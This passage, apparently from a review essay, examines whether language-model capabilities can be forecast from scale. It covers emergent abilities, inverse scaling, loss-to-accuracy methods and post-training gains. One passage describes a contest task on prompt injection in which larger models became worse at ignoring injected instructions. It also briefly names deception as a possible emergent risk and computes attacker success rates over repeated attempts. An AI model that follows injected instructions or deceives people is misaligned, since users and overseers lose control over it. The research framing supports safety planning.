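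This account of the arithmetic results is convincing, but it is less useful for forecasting, because Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves through results from models that already existed. A forecaster has to extrapolate accuracy per token very precisely to predict the next model's score on whole answers. If the forecast accuracy per token is 0.90 and the actual accuracy is 0.95, the predicted score is 35 percent and the actual score is 60 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that real errors are not independent, so *p<sup>n</sup>* is only an approximation.

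### Jumps that survive a smooth metric

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the 2023 paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues offer the most direct counter-evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 benchmarks at intervals during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on varying amounts of the same text. They then plotted task scores against pretraining loss instead of compute.

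Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of size. This supports using loss to predict task performance, at least among models that share a design and training text. On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

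To check whether the threshold was an artefact of the metric, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, which improved somewhat before the threshold. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better), and no model whose loss was above the threshold did better than that. A model can approach 0.75 just by spreading its probability evenly instead of making confident wrong guesses. A smoothly improving Brier score, like LaMDA's, is therefore weak evidence that a model is getting better at picking the right answer.

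Other developers cannot use the 2.2 figure. Loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so the same ability would appear at a different loss in their models. Du and colleagues also do not offer a way to locate a threshold from models that have not reached it. They did not try smooth metrics on the maths problems, and they caution that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

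Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that both camps have overlooked chance. A training run starts from random parameters and takes its data in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Researchers usually train one model per size, so they don't see how much the seed matters. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

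At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned a method that works on longer numbers and those that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model per size could see either a jump or a steady improvement, depending on the seed. No run succeeded below a minimum size, which was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a smooth metric, the loss on each answer's worst token.

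Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so researchers approximated it by retraining parts of a small one. They made 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer in each. They then retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the mix, some copies scored near zero because they failed to give an answer in the required form, and the rest scored 25 percent or more. With the same mix, the 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around chance or better. The loss on MMLU also split into clusters, but the ordinary training loss did not. Someone who had forecast the training loss perfectly could still have been wrong about which cluster a model would land in.

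If frontier models behave this way, forecasts of their abilities should be probabilities, and a developer who trains one large model sees only one of the possible outcomes. The evidence that they do is thin, since it comes from tiny networks and partly reset ones. Much of the MMLU split also concerns answer format, which a little fine-tuning can usually fix. But format can't fully explain Du's threshold, because scores on RACE, a reading test that Du and colleagues presented in a similar multiple-choice form, improved steadily from the start. They suspect that MMLU is harder because it requires knowledge that the question doesn't supply.

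Zhao and colleagues also cite the 2023 paper as showing that 8 percent of the BIG-Bench cases remain emergent. They seem to have got this figure by subtracting 92 from 100. But the 92 percent is the share of claims that used particular metrics, so the remaining 8 percent is not a measured share of abilities that jump under every metric.

### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Performance that improves without any jump can still be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where the connection with compute weakens. They used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters, many of them saved at several points in training. For each question, they calculated how strongly a family's scores correlate with training compute,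 then repeated this after each step in calculating accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the results at each step were as follows.

1. They began with the log-likelihood of the correct answer: the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, out of everything the model could write next. This is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed. About 90 percent of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
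2. They converted the logarithm back into a probability. This leaves the models in the same order, so the rank correlation does not change.
3. They divided that probability by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share among them. Only about 40 percent of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75.
4. They marked the question right if the correct answer had the largest share. The correlation fell again. Calculating a Brier score from the shares instead made little difference.

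The other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the ranking of the metrics across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the correlations, and it held in 82 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the type of correlation.

Predictability falls most in step 3, where the wrong answers enter the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.20 but one wrong answer 0.25, so it gets the question wrong even though its loss on the correct answer is much lower. A scaling law for the correct answer does not predict the 0.25 given to the wrong one.

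Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability among wrong answers do not cancel out over a large benchmark, because accuracy depends on whether one specific wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one. The effect of a shift depends on how close either wrong answer was to doing so, and nothing guarantees an opposite shift on another question. For the same reason, knowing the average probability on wrong answers does not help much in predicting accuracy.

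One proposal for predicting task performance is to fit a separate trend to the probability a model gives each wrong answer to each question as compute grows. This may work because the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as larger models learn what a plausible answer looks like. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the proposal's proponents left open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

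This result qualifies the 2023 paper, in which switching to the Brier score removed the jumps. A score can change smoothly and still be hard to predict. The Brier score correlates with compute better than accuracy does, but it does not restore the predictability lost in step 3, because it also depends on the wrong answers. The finding applies directly only to multiple-choice tests. Hacking exercises and programming tasks have no list of options, and the main obstacle to prediction there is more likely to be the long chain of steps that all have to work.

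### Tasks on which larger models do worse

All of this assumes that scale improves performance. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, with a grand prize of $100,000, to find tasks on which performance gets worse with scale. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Of 99 entries, 11 showed the effect robustly enough to win a third prize of $5,000, and none met the standard for a larger one. The winning tasks are easy for people, and human testers agreed with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time on every task.

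In several of the tasks, what a model learned in training conflicts with what the user asks for. When told to repeat a sentence that contains a typo, small models usually copy the typo, while larger ones more often correct it. In another task, the contestants inserted "not" into ordinary quiz questions, and larger models tended to answer the original question. McKenzie and colleagues also attribute failures to models imitating faulty human reasoning and to examples that are correct but misleading. Hindsight Neglect, the betting task that OpenAI discussed in its GPT-4 report, uses misleading examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that in every example shown to the model, the good bets won and the bad bets lost. A model could therefore learn to judge bets by their outcomes and ignore the odds, which gives the wrong answer when a good bet loses.

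These failures matter for the strategy because a lower loss can make them worse. A model that predicts internet text well should assign a high probability to the usual ending of a familiar quotation, even when the user has asked for a different one.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell as models grew but rose again in sufficiently large ones. With a single worked example in the prompt, the curves for all the tasks became U-shaped or flat. GPT-4's reversal on Hindsight Neglect fits this pattern, though McKenzie and colleagues also show GPT-4 correcting a typing error that it should have copied.

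A trend can also reverse for the worse. One winning task tests prompt injection by giving a model text that contains an instruction, along with a prompt to ignore any such instruction. Performance improved with scale at first and then declined, so a developer who had tested only small models would have expected this security problem to shrink. Zhao and colleagues found one way a dip can arise on a counting task, where average accuracy fell over a range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

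Later work suggests that inverse scaling persists. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger open models, with up to 405 billion parameters, did worse than smaller ones. These problems made up 4 to 11 percent of each benchmark. Searching a large pool for such problems will turn up some by chance, so the very large average effect the paper reports is probably inflated. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which accuracy falls when models use more compute to reason before answering.

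### What a smooth average can hide

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks. Ganguli and colleagues made this point in 2022, and Schaeffer's team cites Gadre and colleagues as finding clearer trends when researchers combine dozens of benchmarks. But averages are smoother because each task has little effect on them, so they can hide a large change in one task. MMLU, for example, covers 57 subjects. If a model's score in one subject rose from 25 to 85 percent and nothing else changed, the average over subjects would rise by about one point. A planner who watched only the average would take the change for noise, even if the subject were virology.

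Stanford's institute for human-centred AI presented the 2023 result as a reason to stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. Schaeffer told the institute that larger models perform better, but that he saw no evidence of anything beyond the sum of their parts. For safety planning, though, an all-or-nothing metric is often the right one. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes ten steps and any failure ends it. Raising the success rate of each step from 80 to 90 percent triples the rate of complete success, from 11 to 35 percent, even if the improvement in each step is smooth.

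The mirage argument gives planners a way to see progress long before a model completes a whole task. Testers can measure success on each step, or the loss on a correct solution, but they must first choose the task and know what a correct solution looks like. Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities, and named inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as possible examples. Testers can't use these measures to track a risk that nobody has described yet.

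Testers also need many attempts per task, because a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry easily. With an 11 percent chance of success per attempt, an attacker has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, a 200-question test usually records no successes, but an attacker who makes about 3,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

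## Methods for predicting task performance, and their record

Several teams have used small models to forecast larger models' task scores, and some of their forecasts were close. Some methods require only a set of small models. Others require results from the start of the larger model's training run or scores from the finished model, so they leave safety planners less time to prepare.

### From loss to average error

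Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public collections of text. They over-trained many of them, which means using more text per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio recommends. Developers often do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run. When Gadre and colleagues plotted the average share of wrong answers against loss, the points followed an exponential curve:

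Err = *ε* − *k* *e*<sup>−*γL*</sup>

Here *ε* is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and *k* and *γ* determine how the error falls as the loss *L* falls. If *ε* and *k* are both 1 and *γ* is the length of the answer in tokens, the formula gives the error rate under the all-or-nothing grading behind the mirage argument. Gadre and colleagues instead fit all three constants to data.

A forecast takes three steps:

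1. Fit a formula that predicts loss from compute and from the ratio of tokens to parameters.
2. Fit the curve above to the losses and error rates of the same small models, plus one larger one.
3. Put the target model's predicted loss into the curve.

The main target was a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute as all the models in the fit combined. The forecast of its average error over 17 tasks was off by 0.05 percent of the true value. Some of that precision was luck, since the same procedure was off by 0.14 and 2.94 percent on the other two training datasets. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest model out of the second step, the forecast was off by 10.64 percent. They could predict loss to within 0.7 percent using models that took less than a tenth as much compute in total.

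Performance on single tasks was much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description, the forecast error rate was off by 26 percent for one training dataset and by about 80 percent for the other two. If the true error rate were 40 percent, a forecast that was off by 80 percent would be either 8 or 72 percent.

Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which a model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by at least 10 points. Their result, like OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score, therefore covers only abilities that small models already show.

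Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed the same data one task at a time. They found a smooth, predictable trend in 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to extrapolate or showed no trend.

The two papers are compatible because an average can be predicted accurately even when some of its tasks have irregular curves. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, is one of the 17 tasks in the accurately predicted average, yet Lourie and colleagues found that its own curve changes direction. The 39 percent figure is specific to the tasks they examined and to models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, some of which were probably too weak for the harder tests. It is evidence that irregular curves are common among well-known benchmarks, but not a measure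 of how likely a new task is to have one on frontier models.

Researchers who compare models trained on different data need to measure every model's loss on the same validation text, and their choice of text can also change how loss relates to task scores. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mix. On CoQA, which tests question answering in conversation, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when the validation text was C4, but at a lower loss when it was computer code. Developers usually change their training data between generations of models, so a curve from loss to score that held for the last generation may not hold for the next. This problem need not arise for a developer who trains every model on the same data.

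The trend found for a task also depends on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues examined ten tasks that another team had also used, and three showed a different trend in the other team's results. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first set of results but improved steadily in the other team's, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the first set, because the other team's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

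The BoolQ result supports a caveat from Lourie and colleagues, who claim only that these forecasts are unreliable under current practice. They point out that neural networks were once notoriously difficult to train, and that training them became routine as researchers learned how to do it. Better measurement may similarly remove some of the irregularity.

### Predicting the loss on the task itself

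Loss on general text may be only weakly related to performance on a particular test. A forecaster can instead predict the loss on the test's correct answers, then convert that into accuracy. Meta did this for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Meta first trained small models on budgets of up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and found the best model size at each budget. It fitted a line predicting those models' loss on the correct answers from their training compute, and extended the line to the flagship's budget. It then fitted an S-shaped curve predicting accuracy from that loss, also using the older Llama 2 models, which had been trained with more compute and so filled in the upper part of the curve. The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, was slightly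 below the flagship's actual score.

Meta extrapolated the line in the first step to 3,800 times the compute of the largest of the small models, but showed the result for only one benchmark. The Llama 2 models also made the second step much easier. A developer without an earlier generation of large models would have to guess where the curve flattens.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used eight benchmarks to test a version that takes less compute. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. From these they predicted the scores of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the two larger models.

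Their formula for the loss on correct answers has the same form as Chinchilla's. The conversion to accuracy is again an S-shaped curve:

Acc = *a* / (1 + *e*<sup>−*k*(*L* − *L*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>) + *b*

As models get stronger, their loss falls and their scores rise from chance toward a perfect score. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the curve to about 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of the ladder models saved during training.

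On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy for both targets. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. ARC Challenge, the benchmark Meta had highlighted, had the largest relative error, about 17 percent for each target. Meta's own forecast on ARC Challenge was more accurate, possibly because its small models went up to 16 billion parameters and it could also use Llama 2 to fit the curve.

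The MMLU forecast is also less useful than it looks. Testers usually list the options with letters and ask the model for a letter, which models can't do until they have several billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues instead scored models by which option's full text had the lowest loss, because small models already beat chance in that format. This let them avoid predicting an emergent ability, and they left the usual format mostly to future work.

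Forecasters can use the ladder models to judge which forecasts to trust before the large run begins. On some benchmarks, the loss of the largest ladder model fluctuated a lot between its last ten checkpoints. The more it fluctuated, the worse the conversion from loss to accuracy tended to be for the 7-billion-parameter target, with a correlation of 0.82. Forecasts were also generally worse for benchmarks with few questions. When Bhagia and colleagues used the same ladder for a 32-billion-parameter model, the errors grew, but they were still larger on the noisier benchmarks.

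Researchers disagree about whether the intermediate step is necessary. Bhagia and colleagues missed by more than 30 points on average when they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) returned to the direct approach and, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), found that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions. Both results concern developers who hold their data and training method constant, which is easier in an experiment than from one generation of commercial models to the next.

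### Using other developers' models

Training a ladder of models of increasing size is too expensive for most outsiders, but they can test models that others have released. Developers differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of training compute, which makes it harder to predict performance from compute across their models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore replaces compute with a measure of general capability.

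They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then looked for a few weighted sums of these scores that account for most of the differences between models. One such sum, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounts for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three together account for about 97 percent. Within a family *f*, these capability scores *S* rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

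*S* ≈ *θ<sub>f</sub>* log *C* + *ν<sub>f</sub>*

The constants *θ<sub>f</sub>* and *ν<sub>f</sub>* describe how efficiently the family turns compute into capability. The error on a new task is an S-shaped function of *S*, with constants that all families share. A forecaster can therefore fit one curve to dozens of models instead of the three to five in a typical family.

The extra models help with emergent abilities, because a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump when a researcher has only five models spread over many orders of magnitude. Ruan and colleagues tested four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei's team had labelled emergent, which were subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the word and Persian tasks, they fitted the curve to models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and predicted the scores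 of larger ones. They lowered the limit to a quarter of that for the arithmetic tasks, because too many of the smaller models were already nearly perfect. They could often use models that were only slightly better than chance to predict where scores would rise sharply, and their predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone.

They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. They report that the predictions held up. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to suit models that had not yet come out.

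Ruan and colleagues made the same kind of prediction for agents, systems that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. They held out the top tenth of models on two agent benchmarks and predicted their scores from models that scored more than 10 points lower. The predictions were accurate and relied heavily on a model's programming score. But the top tenth was only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

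A more basic limitation for safety planners is that the method needs the target model's own scores on standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues predicted how GPT-4 would do as an agent from its results on MMLU, HumanEval and other tests. That can save testers an expensive evaluation of a finished model. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, they would first have to predict its capability scores from compute, using constants that outsiders don't know for most commercial model families.

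Public scores can also mislead. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites earlier work showing that training on the test tasks can make performance look more predictable while mixing in the effect of a model's release date. If newer developers prepare their models for popular benchmarks, a rise in the capability score may partly reflect that preparation.

### Fine-tuning small models to locate a jump

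Planners most want to know about abilities that no current model has. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when such abilities would appear, using only models that still scored near chance.

They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear earlier, at a higher pretraining loss. More examples move the threshold further. If a researcher measures how the threshold moves as the number of examples shrinks, the trend can be extended to a model that has had no fine-tuning and sees only a few examples in its prompt. They described the score at a given pretraining loss *L* with a bent line:

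Score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

The score stays at *B* until the loss falls below the threshold *E*, then rises linearly as the loss falls further. With *n* fine-tuning examples, the threshold is *E* = *k*(log *n*)<sup>*α*</sup> + *c*. Setting *n* to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast.

They fitted this to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the more capable checkpoints from the fit to see how early the method would have worked:

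| Test | How much more compute the first model with the ability had used |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a factor of 4.3 gives about 11 months of warning and a factor of 1.9 gives about five months. The GSM8K figure is somewhat generous, because a forecast from slightly better models failed, although one from still better models succeeded.

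An error of 0.1 in the loss can also matter a lot for larger models. Snell and colleagues give the example of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Each of the three Llama 2 models solved less than 0.2 percent of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching that loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta never trained a larger Llama 2 model.

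Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused anyway, or bring out an ability the model already has. They expect the method to work less well for agents, which must combine many skills, because limited fine-tuning often does little for a model's general ability.

### Learning to extrapolate from past runs

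All these methods assume a particular shape for the curve, which is a poor assumption if tasks behave in as many ways as Lourie and colleagues found. Those three researchers and two others later let a neural network learn the shapes from data. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, NeuNeu, on records of 144 public training runs, each tested on 66 tasks as it progressed.

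NeuNeu's inputs are a model's accuracy on a task so far, the amounts of compute between measurements, and the probability the model gives each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It predicts a range for the accuracy at a later point in the run. The test runs used models of up to 12 billion parameters and included data and model families that were not in NeuNeu's training set. Given the first 20 percent of a run, NeuNeu predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. S-shaped curves that predict accuracy from loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss.

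About 90 percent of the improvement came from using a flexible network that took the accuracy so far as input, and 10 percent came from the token probabilities. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly reliable, as its 80 percent range contained the true accuracy 77.6 percent of the time.

An average error of 2 points is less impressive on tests where scores vary little. On MMLU, NeuNeu was off by 2.0 points, but guessing the average score from the training runs would have been off by only 3.9. The S-shaped curves were also at a disadvantage on new model families, because Hu and colleagues had fitted them to other developers' runs. Bhagia's team fitted its curves to small models from the target's own family, so the comparison doesn't show that NeuNeu would beat a ladder.

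Developers can't use NeuNeu to predict a model's score before a training run begins. A fifth of the way through, they could use it to predict the score the model is heading for, which may leave weeks to prepare safeguards or stop the run. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, in which a model chooses among given answers, not on writing code or acting as an agent.

### How far the forecasts reach

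Methods differ greatly in how far they extrapolate, measured by the compute of the most distant target relative to the largest run in the fit. The figure for Llama 3 applies only to predicting loss from compute.

| Method | Needed from the target model | Extrapolation in compute | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Nothing | About 20 times | Average of 17 language tasks |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Nothing | About 200 times for the 13-billion-parameter model | Eight multiple-choice tests |
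| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Nothing | 3,800 times | ARC Challenge |
| Ruan and colleagues | Its scores on standard benchmarks | About 450 times | Emergent BIG-Bench tasks |
| Snell and colleagues | Nothing | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Four tests on which the small models score near chance |
| Hu and colleagues | The first fifth of its run | 5 times | 66 classification tasks |

The long extrapolations, including the GPT-4 coding forecast at a thousand times the compute, all rely on small models already showing some sign of the ability, or on a test format that reveals it. When small models show no sign of it, the longest demonstrated extrapolation is to about four times the compute. Snell and colleagues make this comparison with GPT-4 themselves, and say that high-stakes decisions may need much earlier warning than their method gives.

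None of the papers in the table tests a forecast of a dangerous capability that was made before the target model existed. Snell and colleagues want such forecasts because of deception, biological risk and malicious software, but the abilities they tested are harmless. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, came closer by forecasting how future agents would perform on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, they predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would succeed 87 percent of the time and agents built with little elicitation effort would succeed 54 percent of the time.

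Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods and chose one that uses a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons judged by people, then converts that rating into a benchmark score. The forecasts therefore don't test whether compute predicts hacking ability. They had checked the methods against past results for 38 models on a general leaderboard, rather than on hacking tasks. They warned that leaving out recent gains from inference compute might make the forecasts too low.

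A developer could run the missing test by publishing a predicted score on a set of hacking exercises before training a model, then testing the finished model with the tools and number of attempts that the prediction assumed. A small set would give a noisy result. At a true success rate of 50 percent, the standard error from chance alone is about 2 percentage points with 500 exercises and about 8 with 40.

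If small models failed every exercise, the developer would need something like Snell's method, which often used a few hundred fine-tuning examples. For a biological weapons task, the developer would have to collect hundreds of worked examples and train a model on them.

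## Capability gained after pretraining

Most forecasts of task performance are based on pretraining compute or the resulting loss. They assume that the rest of the training process stays much the same, but developers have changed it a great deal since 2024. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, calls the earlier period the "pretraining paradigm", when companies improved their models mainly by training them on more data with more compute, so anyone who knew the inputs could roughly predict the result. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models of that time used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Counting only pretraining compute therefore left out about 1 percent of the total, but a larger share of the models' ability.

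### Measuring improvements in units of compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods for improving a model after its initial training. Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a knowledge test are hard to compare, so they converted both into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a method is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. The calculation has four steps:

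1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C*, without the method.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the method.
3. Estimate *C*′, the compute a model would need to reach the second score without the method.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they often had only enough data for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the far larger GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests is at least 20. But the two models come from different developers, and other differences between them may account for part of the gain.

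| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | Over 20 on three kinds of test | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Showing a few solved examples (prompting) | Over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning (prompting) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
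| An agent program that organises repeated attempts (scaffolding) | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned science and maths text | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on human preferences) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

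Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning usually used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. The unit can mislead, however. The InstructGPT row shows a gain in the thousands because extra pretraining does little to make a model follow instructions, so matching the fine-tuned model that way would take thousands of times the compute. A gain of 20 on one benchmark is also much less useful than 20 times the pretraining compute, which would improve a model at nearly everything. The researchers have little confidence in any single figure, and they do not know how far the gains add up when methods are combined or how well they carry over to a much larger model.

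### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published two plots of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. In both, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Developers now had two more resources to scale, but outsiders could extrapolate little from the plots because OpenAI did not release details of how it had trained o1.

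In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of output that led to correct answers more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. They set out to make the results as predictable as pretraining loss, and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each of which is one chip running for an hour. They measured the pass rate *R*, the average share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 maths problems held out from training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

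*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting pass rate, and *A* is the ceiling it approaches as compute *C* grows. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* determines how steeply the pass rate rises around that point.

The largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. It put the ceiling on the pass rate at 0.645, and the measured rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same first half predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Leaving out more of the early results lowered the power law's predicted ceiling to 0.74 but did not change the S-shaped curve's.

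A saturating curve makes extrapolation hard because equal multiples of compute produce unequal gains. In the largest run, *B* was about 1.7. With that value, increasing compute from a tenth of *C*<sub>mid</sub> to *C*<sub>mid</sub> takes the model from 2 to 50 percent of its total gain. The next tenfold increase takes it to 98 percent, and the one after that adds less than 2 percentage points. A forecaster who extends the steep middle of the curve in a straight line will soon predict a pass rate above 1.

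The plateau depends on the combination of model, data and training method, so it isn't a fixed limit on what the model can learn. Khatri and colleagues raised it repeatedly. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the plateau. Some methods that looked better with small amounts of compute fell behind with larger amounts. A developer can use the curve to predict the gains from more compute with today's method, but a safety planner also has to consider future methods.

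The extrapolations are also short. The main one covers a doubling of compute, and another, on a larger model, covers slightly less than a tripling, while extrapolations of pretraining loss have covered factors in the thousands. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted their own curves in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and found that how well the curves predicted performance later in training depended on the mix of training problems and the kind of task tested.

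Cheng and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. In mathematics, their trained models usually solved more problems than the original models on the first attempt, but fewer when given 1,024 attempts at each. This favours the second explanation. If it is right, testers could look for a dangerous ability in the original model by giving it many attempts. However, on a planning task called BoxNet, one model improved on both measures, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on a single attempt and from 34 to 51 percent over 1,024. In a separate comparison, about 13 percent of that model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the original. Sixteen attempts can easily miss a rare strategy, so the comparison does not establish that any of these strategies were new.

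### The GPT-5 case

GPT-5 is the clearest example of how methods that add capability after pretraining made forecasts based on compute less accurate. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much compute as the last. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pretraining would have taken about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, it probably took less than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

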